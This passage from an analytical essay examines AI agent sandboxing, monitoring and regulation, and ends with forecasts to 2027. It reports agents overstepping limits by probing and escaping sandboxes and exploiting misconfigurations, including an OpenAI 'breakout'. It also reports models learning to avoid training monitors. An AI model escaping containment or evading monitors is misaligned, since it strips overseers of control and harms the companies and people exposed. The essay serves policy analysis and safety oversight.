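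Interruptions also waste more time on longer jobs. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. The length of task they could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. If an agent on such a job asks for permission after its user has gone to bed, it may do nothing until morning.

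AI companies also compete on how much their agents can do alone. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that labs are making their models act more independently because it makes business sense and users want it. The piece is from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, but Gwern reached much the same conclusion from economics, and the labs' own product announcements are consistent with it.

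Anthropic distinguishes two ways of slowing down for safety. A company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, which Anthropic says it has done. The whole field can also agree on rules to prevent a race to the bottom, which Anthropic says requires government and industry to coordinate. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more of this coordination. Anthropic's support for an agreement suggests it doubts that voluntary restraint by individual labs will be enough.

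Other differences make loosening less likely. Thousands of administrators decided separately whether to keep SELinux on, and most never heard about one another's mistakes. Only a few labs decide how to contain the most capable models, and they learn from one another's incidents. When OpenAI announced its breakout, for example, Anthropic responded by searching its own test records.

Checks are also taking less staff time. After its July incidents, Anthropic used Claude to search millions of transcripts, far more than a team of people could have read. If a second model can review an agent's actions within seconds, a company no longer has to choose between constant interruptions and no review. Administrators in 2008 who couldn't understand an SELinux error didn't have that option.

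### Legal duties in Europe and California

A law can discourage dropping a protection, as FACEIT's rules did for gamers. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category intended for the most capable ones. According to TNW, providers of these models must ensure adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They must also evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks.

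The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 is to protect the model and the computers it runs on, not to protect outsiders from the model. The article doesn't mention sandboxes, though a regulator could still decide that a lab needs one to reduce systemic risk. The EU's code of practice gives companies a more detailed way to show that they comply, but signing it is voluntary, so the code alone can't oblige every lab to use a sandbox.

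California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law leaves the choice of technical measures largely to the developer, so it doesn't require sandboxing. But if a lab promises in its framework to sandbox its agents, it must publish any material change to that promise and explain the reason for it.

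These duties probably help most with incidents labs would prefer to keep private. Their effect depends on enforcement, and TNW reported in August 2026 that the EU's enforcement unit had about 36 people. No European authority had said publicly that a lab had notified it of any of the summer's incidents. TNW left open whether the incidents met the legal definition of a serious incident.

The duties also apply to developers of the largest models. They do little to stop a small company from giving someone else's coding agent the password to its live database.

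### Software that looks for a way out

The loss of random library addresses on Linux lasted about two years, partly because few people were looking for it. An agent trying to finish a difficult task may test its surroundings thousands of times. If agents found a particular gap in only one run in 10,000, they would have found it about 14 times in the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed. A small mistake in an agent's sandbox may therefore do harm much sooner than the same mistake on an ordinary server.

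This makes loosening containment more dangerous, though not more likely. An agent's sandbox also has to improve as the agent does, because a sandbox that was strong enough for last year's model may be too weak for this year's, even if nobody has changed a setting.

Labs can use the same abilities to find weaknesses first. Anthropic has used its models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. During training, a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it might also learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic changed the version of its new classifier that runs during training to keep from encouraging this.

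Microsoft proposed two different ways to deal with such models in 2026. One was a draft code of conduct for its own AI, released in September. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the code would require a model never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand. A model that broke the code while completing a task would count as having failed. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027. The rules are sensible, but a model may learn them imperfectly, and a code of conduct can't block an action.

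A month later, Microsoft's chief executive took a different approach in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), arguing that companies should treat a model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. He says they should assume this has already happened and contain the model from the start. The controls on what the model can reach must be outside it, following a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

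Nadella accepts that models can usefully check one another, but warns that a company may end up with "nested black boxes", in which one model that nobody fully understands monitors another. This is a fair criticism of Claude Code's auto mode when the sandbox is off. It applies less to Codex, whose reviewer judges only actions that would leave a sandbox.

Microsoft hasn't consistently applied Nadella's advice to its own products. Copilot in VS Code had its sandbox off by default when Zhong and colleagues compared coding agents earlier in 2026. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has a commercial reason to recommend more controls. The advice is still good, but turning Copilot's sandbox on by default would be stronger evidence of Microsoft's commitment than an essay.

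### Predictions to the end of 2027

The percentages below are judgements based on the earlier cases, not calculations. Each prediction covers the period to the end of 2027.

| Who | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual developers | Most Claude Code and Codex sessions will run without a person approving each risky command | 95% | Company figures showing that most sessions use manual approval |
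| Individual developers | At least 10% of interactive Claude Code sessions will still start in bypass mode | 65% | A lower figure from Anthropic |
| Individual developers | If Anthropic turns Claude Code's sandbox on by default, most users will leave it on | 80% | Figures showing that most users turned it off within six months |
| Companies deploying agents | At least three large software vendors will tell customers to turn off or bypass an agent's sandbox to make a product work | 80% | A broad search of installation guides that finds fewer than three |
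| Companies deploying agents | Public incidents will more often involve access that a company allowed than an escape from a working sandbox | 90% | A large collection of incidents in which escapes are more common |
| Labs' internal use | Anthropic and OpenAI will still require a sandbox or automated review for their most autonomous agents | 85% | A company document or credible staff account showing that either lab dropped the requirement |
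| Labs' internal use | At least one of the two will disclose harm that an exception or a misconfiguration made possible | 75% | No such disclosure, despite outside investigators having good access |
| Labs' high-risk tests | Anthropic and AISI will still deny agents open internet access by default in hacking tests | 80% | New test rules that allow it by default |
| Labs' high-risk tests | A review will find that a lab's staff skipped a required check or let a test continue after a serious alert | 65% | A year of independent reviews that find no such case |

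Developers have little reason to return to manual approval. Some participants in Schreuders and colleagues' AppArmor test were already clicking through requests, and coding agents make far more of them. Developers might change their minds after a disaster that automated review clearly should have stopped, but they would probably ask for a better automated reviewer first.

The forecast for bypass mode is less certain. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode before Anthropic made automated review the default, and many of those users now have a convenient alternative. Experience with SELinux's permissive mode suggests that some won't switch, because people can easily forget to undo a setting that causes no visible trouble.

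Fedora is the best precedent for a sandbox that is on by default, since most of the machines in its 2008 count enforced SELinux. But Fedora's developers had first narrowed the SELinux policy so that it broke fewer programs. Claude Code's sandbox still stops most database drivers from connecting. If Anthropic turned the sandbox on by default without fixing such problems, many more people might turn it off.

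Some software vendors instruct customers to weaken SELinux in their installation guides. Vendors whose products fail inside an agent's sandbox will also have to choose between supporting the sandbox and telling customers to turn it off. The SELinux precedent suggests that they will tell customers to turn it off. This prediction would be wrong if vendors supplied narrow exceptions instead, as openSUSE did for Steam and Lutris.

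Companies should expect incidents like the one at PocketOS, where the agent didn't need to defeat a sandbox. Those that worry mainly about an ingenious sandbox escape may overlook passwords stored in their own code.

The labs are more likely to keep containment on for their internal agents because, like Google with SELinux in Android, they write the rules, control the machines and can do the engineering work themselves. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. These measures should prevent a single employee from undoing the company's policy by mistake, but they won't prevent every misconfiguration. Anthropic has already found several that its models had used.

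AISI's staff have seen what open internet access can lead to, which is a reason to expect the new limits on it to last for high-risk tests. The greatest threat to these limits is probably the argument that tests should be realistic, which will become more persuasive if a model passes a sealed test and then does something dangerous after release.

The checks around those tests are more fragile because they depend on people's judgement. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff let their test continue. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their rules, but staff will still have to apply them when a release is late. METR's new access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of noticing if staff there don't.
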